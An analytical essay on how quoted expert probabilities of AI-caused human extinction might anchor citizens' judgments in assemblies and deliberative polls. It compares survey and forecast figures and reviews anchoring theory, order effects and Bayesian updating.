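# How expert probability figures for AI extinction influence lay judgments in public deliberation

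## Anchoring, public deliberation and the AI extinction figures in circulation

Before a group of citizens deliberates about artificial intelligence, its members usually read a briefing and hear from witnesses. Some AI researchers think AI could kill everyone, and many of them estimate the probability. The writer of the briefing has to decide which estimates to quote, in what order, and whether to print them as percentages or as odds such as "1 in 30". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts two extremes: the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, believes it is effectively zero. A writer could compile a short, accurate list of estimates that are all below 5%, or one in which they are all at least 50%.

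The briefing writer's choice of which figures to quote matters because of anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have just seen. If anchoring affects citizens as it affects laboratory subjects, that choice may shape what they believe about extinction, and perhaps what they recommend.

A proposed global citizens' assembly on AI would face this problem on a large scale, because someone would have to tell its members how large experts think the danger is. On 23 September 2026 the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, called for such an assembly to consider the pace of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) notes that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both said earlier that month that the pace should ease. It argues that the race would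 go on anyway, since Washington and Beijing each fear that restraint would give the other the lead. Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters who trust one another bring down a stag together, while a hunter who loses faith in the rest settles for a hare. On that view, labs and governments need assurance more than coercion, so they need a way to verify that rivals are holding back and a witness whom every side finds credible. Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators whom the labs engage, and who judge by thresholds the labs define, cannot reassure a rival government. They propose an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both labs and national governments.

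### Anchors, credences and deliberative bodies

Anchoring is the pull of a number people have just heard on their own estimates. If you ask one friend whether a second-hand bicycle is worth more or less than €900, and another whether it is worth more or less than €90, the first will usually give a higher best guess, though neither has learned anything about the bicycle. If you took the €900 from a raffle ticket, it is an arbitrary anchor, meaning a number that carries no information about the quantity being estimated. If a bicycle mechanic had suggested €900, your friend would have had good reason to move towards it.

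A probability attributed to an expert or a group of experts (an "expert figure" from here on) is more like the mechanic's price than the raffle ticket. It may inform and anchor at the same time. Its effect is hard to judge because some movement towards it is sensible and too much is a mistake, but the two look alike to an observer. Researchers often measure this movement as the weight on advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advised figure divided by the distance between that figure and their first estimate. Someone who starts at 2%, hears 10% and ends at 4% has moved two of the eight percentage points, a weight of 25%.

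Order effects and response formats can also influence judgments. An order effect is a difference in the final judgment caused only by the sequence in which people received the same information, for instance when one group hears the alarmed witness before the sceptical one and another group hears them in reverse. The response format is how an organiser collects answers, whether through an open box, a slider, a choice of ranges, a percentage or "1 in X". A format can introduce numbers, such as the ends of a slider, even when the briefing has none.

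Each of these figures is a credence, the probability a person gives to a claim. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on many different days can check her credence by seeing whether it rains on about three in ten of them. Nobody can check a credence in human extinction that way, because extinction can happen at most once and would leave no one to record it. The AI extinction probability is the credence that AI will cause human extinction. The popular label "p(doom)" is looser. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines it as the probability that AI causes extinction, while Field uses it for existential catastrophe, and in common use it often includes permanent disempowerment, where people survive but lose control of their future.

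Two main kinds of deliberative body might receive such figures. A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen by lot, who learn about a subject, discuss it and vote on recommendations. In a deliberative poll, a random sample answers the same questionnaire before and after a briefing and small-group discussion. If a quoted figure changes people's opinions, the two sets of answers can show the change, provided the questionnaire asks for a probability. A figure could also influence an assembly's recommendations, but there might be no record of what members believed at the start.

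### The figures a briefing could quote

The best-known figure from a broad group of researchers comes from an October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. One question asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents typed in a number, and the question gave no timeframe for the outcome. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered it, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study that adapted the question for an audience at Harvard.

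Later surveys have added to this without quite replacing it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey of AI researchers on 7 November 2026, leading with the finding that more than half of those questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This policy preference is useful to a briefing writer, but it is not a probability. Field's survey of 111 experts likewise asked for agreement with statements. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so some must have agreed with both.

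A recent figure is available only from a narrower group. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, from 2026, covers people who work on the problem professionally and were attending a meeting about it. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34.1%. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine respondents (15%) said 70% or more.

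*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 question and found a median answer of 10.0%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. In November 2026, it still used the 2023 researchers as the human comparison.

The lowest figures with a documented method come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (forecasters with a record of high accuracy on short-term questions). Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts. Because nobody could collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction by 2100, the organisers rewarded participants on the long-run questions for predicting each other's answers. The median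 estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% (about 1 in 260) among superforecasters and 3% (about 1 in 33) among AI experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives headline figures of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. These are for extinction from all causes, so a hurried reader can easily mistake them for the AI figures. Participants in the tournament also stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The superforecasters have already been too low on at least one shorter-term question. Their median forecast for the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, and GPT-4 seems to have cost about $60 million or more. That one error is little evidence about extinction, but it is a reason not to treat their record on short-term, mostly geopolitical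 questions as proof that they are more reliable than the experts on AI extinction.

The most widely reported individual figure of 2026 is probably that of Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In early September a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives", in a post that drew over 110 million views according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hubinger responded on X that AI could kill all humans, and wrote: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Other researchers followed with their own estimates. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports an estimate of at least 10% from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a level Nanda called "ridiculously high". *Will AI kill us all—or just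 make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), by the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, cites two much larger figures, about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, and reportedly 70% from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Older statements also remain in use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both on outcomes vaguer than extinction.

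| Who | When | Outcome | Horizon or condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None given | 20% |
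| Dario Amodei | 2023 | Something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation | None given | 10–25% |
| AI safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34.1% |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next ten years | More than 10% |
| Neel Nanda | September 2026 | Human extinction | None given | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving | 2026 | Human extinction | None given | About 50% |
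| Marcus Williams | September 2026 | Human extinction | Three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% (reported) |

Some prominent experts describe the risk in words rather than numbers. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". A briefing that listed only percentages would omit this assessment.

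### How the same opinions yield different numbers

Few rows in that table answer the same question, and a good part of the spread between them comes from that.

Reports of the 2023 AI Impacts survey can quote either its median or its mean. The median is the answer of the researcher in the middle, and the mean is the total of the answers divided by the number of researchers. A minority with very high answers therefore raises the mean without changing the median. For example, ten people who answer 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 75% have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.4%, close to the survey's results. Both figures are correct, but "The typical AI researcher says 5%" and "AI researchers say 16% on average" will give a reader quite different starting points.

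*An International Agreement* reports that 38% of respondents to the same survey gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Field puts the figure at roughly 40% and describes it as the share giving more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. The change in wording matters because people like round numbers, and "more than" excludes everyone who answered exactly 10%.

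The outcome being estimated matters at least as much. The 2023 question joined extinction and disempowerment with an "or", so the answers can't be used to work out how much of the 5% belongs to each. A briefing that says researchers put the chance of *extinction* at 5% therefore goes beyond the question they answered. Some of the safety leaders in the 2026 survey pointed out that permanent disempowerment need not be a catastrophe if human values survive it. The tournament asked about catastrophe and extinction separately. Its superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 2.13%, more than five times the 0.38% they gave to extinction.

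Small changes in wording can also produce inconsistent answers. AI Impacts randomly assigned other groups of its respondents to variants of the extinction question. One variant asked about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by human inability to control advanced AI. This is only one way AI advances could lead to that outcome, so it cannot be more probable than the outcome in the general question. Yet the median answer was 10%, twice the 5% median for the general question, perhaps because a named mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine. A difference of five percentage points between two expert figures may therefore reflect only the phrasing.

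Some researchers objected to the questions themselves. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich complained that some questions assumed machines will eventually be able to do every possible task, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and later regretted it, because the questions asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism. The variant on loss of control does specify a mechanism, though a broad one, and its answers were higher. So even if van Erven is right that the questions were underspecified, it doesn't follow that they inflated the result.

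The time horizon is the detail readers most easily overlook. Hubinger's "more than 10%" looks about three times as high as the 3% given by the tournament's AI experts, but his figure covers ten years, while theirs covers 78. If we assume, only for illustration, that the risk is the same every year, 3% by 2100 is about 0.4% per decade, and Hubinger's figure is more than 25 times as high. On the same assumption, 10% per decade from 2026 compounds to roughly 54% by 2100.

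Briefings should not present figures calculated by spreading the risk evenly over time as the experts' own estimates, because experts do not spread it evenly. The tournament's superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%. Spreading their 0.38% for the century evenly would give about 0.04% for those years, several hundred times more, so they evidently placed nearly all of the risk later in the century. Someone who expects a dangerous transition soon, and relative safety if humanity gets through it, would place most of the risk early. In the 2023 survey, one version of the question covered only the next hundred years, yet the median stayed at 5% and the mean fell only to 14.4%. Either the researchers thought nearly all of the risk falls within a century or they paid little attention to the limit.

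The conditions attached to a forecast matter in a similar way. Williams's 70% assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown, and an assembly may have to vote on those same policies. Quoted without that condition, the figure sounds like an unconditional prediction, when it is closer to an argument for regulation. In a follow-up survey to the tournament, superforecasters raised their extinction forecast from 0.225% to 1% when the organisers told them to assume that human-level or economically transformative AI would arrive by 2070. Much of their optimism therefore came from doubt that such systems would arrive by then. A reader in late 2026 who no longer shares that doubt should probably not take 0.38% as the superforecasters' view of the danger from the systems now expected.

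The figures also depend on which experts were asked. In Field's survey, agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated averaged 1.57 out of 5 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. The gap is large, but the exact values are unreliable because safety researchers made up only about a tenth of a small sample and only one in ten of the people Field emailed replied. The tournament had a selection problem as well. About 42% of its experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading threat, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who already worry about AI go into AI safety, and they may also be more likely to answer a survey on it. Their concern could still be justified, since it might result from studying the matter closely, but briefings should describe the experts they cite.

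Even a figure first published with its outcome and time horizon can lose those details when others report it. Hubinger's post stated both in a ten-word sentence, but within days some coverage had dropped or changed the horizon. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* kept the ten years, while that of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) left them out. Shendruk, who objects that such numbers have no data behind them, quoted the post correctly but then restated it as a chance that AI will destroy us by 2030, which shortens the horizon from ten years to about four.

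The writer's last choice is which units to use. "0.38%" and "about 1 in 260" express the same probability, but in a public survey that accompanied the tournament, lay answers differed by orders of magnitude when respondents were asked for odds instead of percentages and shown different examples.

### Whether the experts were anchored too

Experts may be anchored too, because they also read other people's numbers before giving their own. The organisers of the 2022 tournament supplied background material with each question, and for AI risk it included seven figures from earlier forecasts and surveys. Four were 5%, and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The "1 in 10" was the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe, a broader outcome than the extinction that participants had to forecast.

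One participant, whose own forecast was 22%, suspected that the list had lowered other people's forecasts. Ord's 10% and a similar estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith served as the "doomer" opinion, and people may not have wanted to look more extreme than that. A reader of the results suspected a pull towards 5%, and thought it no coincidence that the experts' median was close to that figure. Both suspicions could be right, because a figure of 10% could lower the forecast of someone inclined to say 30% and raise that of someone inclined to say 0.1%.

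The results do not show how much the list of earlier forecasts influenced participants. Superforecasters had the same list as the experts and finished at 0.38%, far below almost every forecast on it, so the list alone cannot have determined the answer. They may be better at resisting such influence, or they may have reasonably discounted the listed forecasts because most came from one intellectual community and could share its errors. The experts had often thought about the question for years. An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity to a related worry about odds and percentages, argued that the method of asking has less effect on people with considered views. A critic answered that "less" could still be a great deal. No comparison group forecast without the list, and few participants changed their minds during the tournament, so the size of any effect remains unknown.

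Using an earlier estimate is not always anchoring, either. Another participant recalled that perhaps an eighth of their group had imitated Carlsmith's forecast, which multiplies the probabilities of a chain of steps, but used their own numbers. That is closer to borrowing a method, although a borrowed method can still bias the result. The same participant speculated that long chains of this kind tend to give around 5% whoever fills them in.

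A similar doubt applies to the survey answers of the 2026 safety leaders, who had access to memos written for their meeting. One person involved accepted that recent reading had probably influenced some attendees, but thought it likely that many had completed the survey before reading the memos. The language models' estimates almost certainly depend on the human ones, which circulate in the text the models learned from, and their median of 10% may largely reflect that text.

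Five expert figures listed in a briefing look like independent estimates. If several of the experts had read the same earlier numbers, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, and a citizen who changes their own estimate a lot because the experts roughly agree is counting some of that evidence more than once.

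## Theory: how a quoted number changes an estimate, and when that is a mistake

Numbers can change people's estimates even when they don't come from an expert. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel showed 10 and 45% when it showed 65.

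Psychologists still disagree about why this happens. The disagreement matters in practice for an assembly on AI, because some explanations imply that a quoted figure changes how dangerous people think AI is, while others imply that it changes only the number they write down.

### Four accounts of anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation was insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the number, adjust it and stop too soon. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, describe the process as a loop. A person asks whether the number is plausible and, if it isn't, moves it in the right direction and asks again, until she reaches a value that seems plausible enough. Plausible values form a range, so people who start outside it stop at the nearest end. For example, a citizen who would accept anything from 1% to 10% as the probability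 of AI extinction would answer 10% after hearing 50%, and 1% after hearing 0.01%.

This doesn't explain why a figure of 5% would move her. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack point out in *Anchoring effect* that people have no reason to adjust a number they already find acceptable, yet such numbers still anchor them. It is also unclear whether people adjust from other people's numbers at all. *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004) found that they adjust from starting points they think of themselves and know to be wrong, but not from uncertain numbers that someone else supplies. An expert's figure is the second kind of number, although later researchers have dropped the distinction.

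If adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. Röseler and colleagues tested this in four preregistered experiments with 898 participants. Time pressure had no detectable effect on anchoring (the average correlation was 0.02). They concluded that the current model is wrong, though they would keep a version in which people adjust back and forth. A few extra seconds of thought probably won't reduce a figure's influence on a citizen. Days of deliberation might, since the experiments only tested time limits from one second to about two minutes.

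*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) proposes that people also stop adjusting early because they avoid extreme adjustments. Someone who hears 50% but suspects the answer is 0.1% would have to move across almost half the scale, and might stop at 5% because that already feels like a large correction.

A second explanation is selective recall, which Strack and Mussweiler proposed in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*. If a questionnaire asks whether the chance that AI will cause human extinction is above or below 25%, a person considers whether 25% could be right and recalls things that support it, such as the speed of recent progress or the researcher who resigned in protest. Those thoughts are still fresh when she gives her own estimate, so it comes out high. If the question had used 0.4%, she would have recalled failed predictions of doom and how hard it would be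 to kill everyone.

The most direct evidence for this came from measuring how fast people recognised words. Mussweiler and Strack asked some participants whether the average German car cost more or less than 40,000 marks, and others whether it cost more or less than 20,000. Those given the higher price were quicker to recognise words such as "Mercedes" and "BMW", while those given the lower price were quicker to recognise "VW".

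If selective recall is right, people who hear an expert figure come away with reasons as well as a number, and they may still have those reasons in mind when they vote. The effect should therefore last, and Mussweiler found anchoring a week after people had considered a number. The effect should also be weaker when the figure is for a different quantity. A question about the height of the Brandenburg Gate moves estimates of its height more than estimates of its width, so a figure for AI catastrophe should move estimates of extinction less than a figure for extinction would. A long briefing might strengthen the effect, because people who know more have more information to search for reasons. Chapman and Johnson found more anchoring among people who had more information available.

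The account has done badly in replications. Harris and colleagues (2019) ran four experiments with a test designed to detect selective recall, and a fifth with another method, and found no sign of it. An online record of replications lists their work as the only attempt to repeat *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks*, the study with the German cars, and marks it as failed. Röseler and colleagues regard the account as falsified, which may be too strong. *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* reported results that fit the account, and Harris and colleagues thought some of the earlier tests had a shaky theoretical basis. If so, failing those tests is weaker evidence against the account.

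Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon suggested that anchors distort how people use the response scale without changing their beliefs about the thing being judged. To someone who has read "0.01%", 5% feels large, so if she thinks of the danger as small but real, she may write 1% instead of 5%. If so, a briefing that quotes 0.01% could lower the average answer on a questionnaire without changing anyone's view of the danger, and votes and answers given in words should stay the same.

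Scale distortion should also be short-lived, because the next number on the same scale would distort the scale again. In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, Bahník (2021) had 512 people in Prague compare thirteen objects, such as the Eiffel Tower, with random numbers of metres from a simulated slot machine. After all the comparisons, they estimated each object's size. Twelve other questions in metres separated each random number from the matching estimate, yet estimates were about 234 metres higher after an anchor of 1,000 than after an anchor of 1. The random number given for the preceding object had no clear effect. *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring* showed in four experiments that anchors can also work across different units, which scale distortion does not explain. Bahník still thinks scale distortion explains why one estimate affects the next. Asking for the probability of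 nuclear war immediately before that of AI extinction could produce such an effect.

The fourth account is that people carry over an assumption from ordinary conversation, where they expect speakers to mention things for a reason. The philosopher Paul Grice described this principle, and *Judgement in a social context* (Schwarz, 1993) applied it to experiments, where participants assume they should use the information the experimenter gives them. A citizen who finds 25% in an official briefing may infer that the organisers would only print a figure that some serious person believes, and that the truth is probably near it.

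On this account, both the speaker and the way the number is expressed matter. *The power of precise numbers* (2013) found that precise numbers such as $29.75 moved estimates more than round ones such as $30, but only when the numbers came from a human communicator rather than an automated procedure. If the same holds for probabilities, a named witness who says "0.38%" may have more influence than one who says "under half a percent". But conversational inference can't be the whole explanation, because Tversky and Kahneman's subjects were influenced by a number they had watched a wheel produce. Strack and Mussweiler even found that people gave higher estimates of Gandhi's age after considering whether he had lived to 140.

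Several of these processes may operate together. *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring*, a recent conference paper, argues that two of them do. Mussweiler and colleagues suggest that conversational inference can determine which number people use as a standard of comparison, and that selective recall then produces most of the effect. An expert figure in a briefing seems likely to influence readers in both ways, since the organiser has vouched for its relevance and the surrounding text gives them reasons to recall.

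### Measuring the movement

The anchoring index compares two groups who saw different anchors:

anchoring index = (high-anchor group's median − low-anchor group's median) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the medians were as far apart as the anchors.

The choice of anchors affects the result, so Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, used the 15th and 85th percentiles of answers from a separate calibration group that saw no anchor. These values are low and high without being absurd. Researchers can also express each anchored estimate as a percentile of the calibration group's answers. This would be useful for AI extinction, where many answers are close to zero and a few are very high. A fall from the 50th percentile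 to the 30th is the same size whether people answered in percentages or as "1 in X".

Weight on advice follows one person instead of comparing groups:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice is the change in a person's estimate divided by the difference between the advice and her first estimate. It is 0 if she ignores the advice, 1 if she adopts it, and negative if she moves away from it. The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. Someone who starts at 4.9%, hears 5% and ends at 6% has a weight of 11.

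If everyone moved the same fraction of the way towards the anchor, the anchoring index would equal the weight on advice. Experiments on anchoring and on advice can also look much alike. In one anchoring experiment, Röseler and colleagues presented the anchor as another participant's answer, and noted that this made it similar to a study of advice.

### When moving is a mistake

Neither measure shows whether a person was wrong to move. For that we need a standard of how far she ought to have moved, and the usual one is Bayes' rule, which tells people how to revise a probability when they receive evidence. It is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

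new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a citizen starts at 2%, which is odds of 2 to 98, and then hears a well-informed researcher say 10%. She thinks the researcher is three times more likely to say this if extinction is coming than if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying her odds by 3 gives 6 to 98, a probability of about 5.8%, and her weight on advice is 0.47.

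A second citizen might think the researcher would say 10% in either world. His likelihood ratio is then 1, so he should stay at 2%. No track record can show which citizen is right, so a wide range of responses is defensible, and even a large move towards a competent expert's figure is not in itself evidence of bias. Moving too little can also be a mistake, and Röseler and colleagues note that people in advice experiments typically give too little weight to what others tell them.

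There are three situations, though, in which Bayes' rule gives a definite answer without anyone having to decide how far to trust the expert.

Arbitrary anchors are the clearest case of a mistake. A wheel of fortune is equally likely to stop at 25 whether or not AI will kill everyone, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and estimates should not change. If groups who saw different random numbers give systematically different estimates, that is a mistake, provided they believed the numbers were random. Ioannidis (2023) varied how much people knew about how an anchor was chosen, and found that the anchor's perceived informativeness affected how they valued goods. An experimenter could show some people a random 25% and others an expert's 25%. If the expert's figure moved people no further than the random one, they would seem to be getting little information from the expertise.

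Another test is whether the order of witnesses changes people's estimates. Multiplying by the same likelihood ratios gives the same result in any order, so two groups who hear the same witnesses in opposite orders should reach the same average estimate, provided the order carries no information. But a witness who speaks last can rebut the others, and an organiser might save the most reliable witness for the end. Organisers can prevent the first problem by using fixed written statements and the second by drawing lots for the order.

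A reader who understands both "0.4%" and "1 in 250" should respond to them identically. If people who read the percentage give different estimates from people who read "1 in 250", at least one group has made a mistake, though the difference alone doesn't show which.

### Hogarth and Einhorn's model of order effects

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, published in its full form in 1992, explains why order matters to people even when it shouldn't. The current belief acts as an anchor, and each new item adjusts it:

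new belief = old belief + weight × (value of the item − reference point)

The reference point depends on how people treat the item. If they treat it as evidence for or against a claim, the reference point is zero, and evidence against the claim has a negative value. If they treat it as an estimate of the answer, the reference point is their current belief, and they move part of the way toward the estimate.

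The model includes a contrast effect, in which a stronger belief falls further after negative information and rises less after positive information (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993, *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*). In the simplest version, the weight for a negative item is the current belief, and the weight for a positive item is one minus the current belief.

Suppose someone thinks a claim is 50% likely, then hears an argument for it worth +0.5 and an argument against it worth −0.5. If she hears the supporting argument first, her estimate rises to 75% and then drops to 37.5%. If she hears the opposing argument first, it drops to 25% and then rises to 62.5%. The later argument has more influence, which psychologists call a recency effect. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency effects that were larger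 when the conflicting items were further apart.

*Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) explains that, for auditors examining a company's accounts, the order of arguments is predicted not to matter when they all point the same way. An argument worth +0.5 removes half of the remaining doubt and one worth +0.2 removes a fifth, so together they leave 40% of the original doubt in either order.

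The model also predicts that order effects depend on when people are asked for their answer. Those who revise it after every item should give more weight to the latest items (recency), while those who answer only once, after a short and simple series, should lean towards the first item, because it becomes the starting point for their summary of the rest. Members polled after each witness could therefore show the opposite order effect from members polled only at the end.

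Expert figures fit the estimate version better than the version with points for and against, because a witness who says 25% has already given an answer on the scale. In the estimate version, the order of witnesses can matter even when they broadly agree that the risk is high. If a person moves the same fraction *w* of the way to each of two figures, her final answers in the two orders differ by *w*² times the gap between the figures. If *w* is 0.4, she ends four percentage points higher when she hears 25% and then 50% than when she hears 50% first.

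### An illustrative example, and why the scale matters

In this example, a citizen first estimates the probability of AI extinction at 10%. She then hears 0.4% from one witness and 25% from another, and each time moves her estimate two-fifths of the way towards the figure she hears. The two figures are close to the median estimates of the 2022 superforecasters and the 2026 safety leaders, though the example ignores that those groups answered different questions.

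If she averages percentages and hears the low figure first, her estimate falls from 10% to 6.2% and then rises to 13.7%. If she hears the high figure first, it rises to 16% and then falls to 9.8%.

She might instead average log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). Log-odds are 0 at 50% and negative below that, with values of −1.10 at 25%, −2.20 at 10% and −5.52 at 0.4%. Equal steps on this scale multiply the odds by equal amounts, so the distance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 is about the same as from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. Moving 0.4 of the way from 10% to 0.4% on this scale takes her to −3.53, or 2.9%. Moving 0.4 of the way from there to 25% takes her to −2.55, or 7.2%.

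| Scale she averages on | Order of the figures | After one figure | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 0.4%, then 25% | 6.2% | 13.7% |
| Percentages | 25%, then 0.4% | 16.0% | 9.8% |
| Log-odds | 0.4%, then 25% | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| Log-odds | 25%, then 0.4% | 14.7% | 3.7% |

The order effect arises because she moves 40% of the way to each figure as she hears it. The last figure therefore makes up 40% of her final answer, and the earlier one only 24%. She could avoid this by moving halfway to the first figure and a third of the way to the second, which gives her own estimate and the two experts' figures equal shares. She would then finish at 11.8% on the percentage scale, or 5.0% on the log-odds scale, whichever figure she heard first.

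The scale matters so much because small probabilities are close together in percentages and far apart in log-odds. Her starting point of 10% is closer to 0.4% than to 25% in percentage points, but three times as far from 0.4% as from 25% in log-odds. If she averages percentages, a single low figure can't take her below 6%, even if it is zero, whereas a figure of 99% would lift her to about 46%, so one very alarmed witness can easily outweigh several sceptics. She would also end up at about 6% whether a sceptic said 0.4% or 0.004%. If she averages log-odds, 0.4% takes her to 2.9% and 0.004% to less than 0.5%, but she can't include a probability of exactly zero because it has no finite log-odds.

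The measures have the same problem. If someone moves from 2% to 4% on hearing 10%, the weight they give the quoted number is 0.25 when measured in percentage points and 0.42 when measured in log-odds.

Either scale can be reasonable. If the citizen sets her own estimate aside and thinks that one witness is right, but has no idea which, she should give the plain average of their figures, 12.7%. If she thinks that both witnesses judged the same evidence with some random error, averaging their log-odds makes more sense and gives 3.5%. Few people will have considered which of these they believe, so the units used may influence which scale they choose. Percentages may encourage people to think in percentage points, and "1 in X" may encourage them to think in ratios. In the table, changing the scale moves the final answer by more than six percentage points, while changing the order moves it by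 less than four. An organiser who draws lots for the order of the witnesses but ignores the units might therefore address only the smaller problem.

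## Experiments on individuals: arbitrary numbers, scales and risk estimates

Researchers test whether real people move towards quoted numbers, as the citizen in that example does, by assigning the numbers at random, so that any systematic difference between groups must come from the number. Tversky and Kahneman secretly rigged their wheel of fortune to stop at one of two numbers. Subjects' estimates moved towards the number they saw, even when they were paid for accuracy.

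*Judgment under Uncertainty* also showed that people can anchor on numbers they produce themselves. Students who quickly estimated 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while students who saw the same product written from 1 up to 8 gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little from that partial result. Someone who estimates the probability of AI extinction by multiplying the chances of several steps might also adjust too little, but would end too high, because each further step should lower the product.

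### Estimates of nuclear war

Most early experiments on anchoring used questions about which few people have strong views, such as the number of African countries in the United Nations. The psychologist Scott Plous wanted to know whether the effect also occurred with a subject that people had thought about and cared about. Between January 1985 and May 1987, he gave several versions of a survey on nuclear war to more than 2,000 people. He published the results in *Thinking the unthinkable* (1989) and summarised them in a textbook chapter, *Anchoring and Adjustment*.

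Plous asked one group whether the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union was above or below 1%, and another group whether it was above or below 90% (99% in one version). Both groups then gave their best estimate as a percentage, while a third group gave an estimate without considering any number first. In every version of the survey, people who had considered 1% gave lower estimates than the third group, and people who had considered 90% or 99% gave higher ones. Familiarity with nuclear issues and concern about them seemed to make no difference. Asking for the chance that a war would not happen, rather than the chance that it would, also made no significant difference.

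This experiment is the closest early parallel to AI extinction, because its subject also frightens people and nobody can look up the answer or calculate it from past frequencies. The third group, which saw no figure, is especially useful to a briefing writer, who can also choose to quote none. Its answers show that a low number can pull estimates below what people would otherwise have said, so a briefing that quotes only sceptics is no more neutral than one that quotes only the alarmed.

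The parallel with AI is imperfect. By 1985 Americans had lived with nuclear weapons for forty years, while a member of an assembly on AI may never have estimated the probability of extinction before. People might be easier to anchor on a new question, although Plous's finding on familiarity is some evidence against a big difference. His anchors were also close to the ends of the scale. A briefing could include a pair like that, such as Yampolskiy's 99% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, but many would quote figures closer together.

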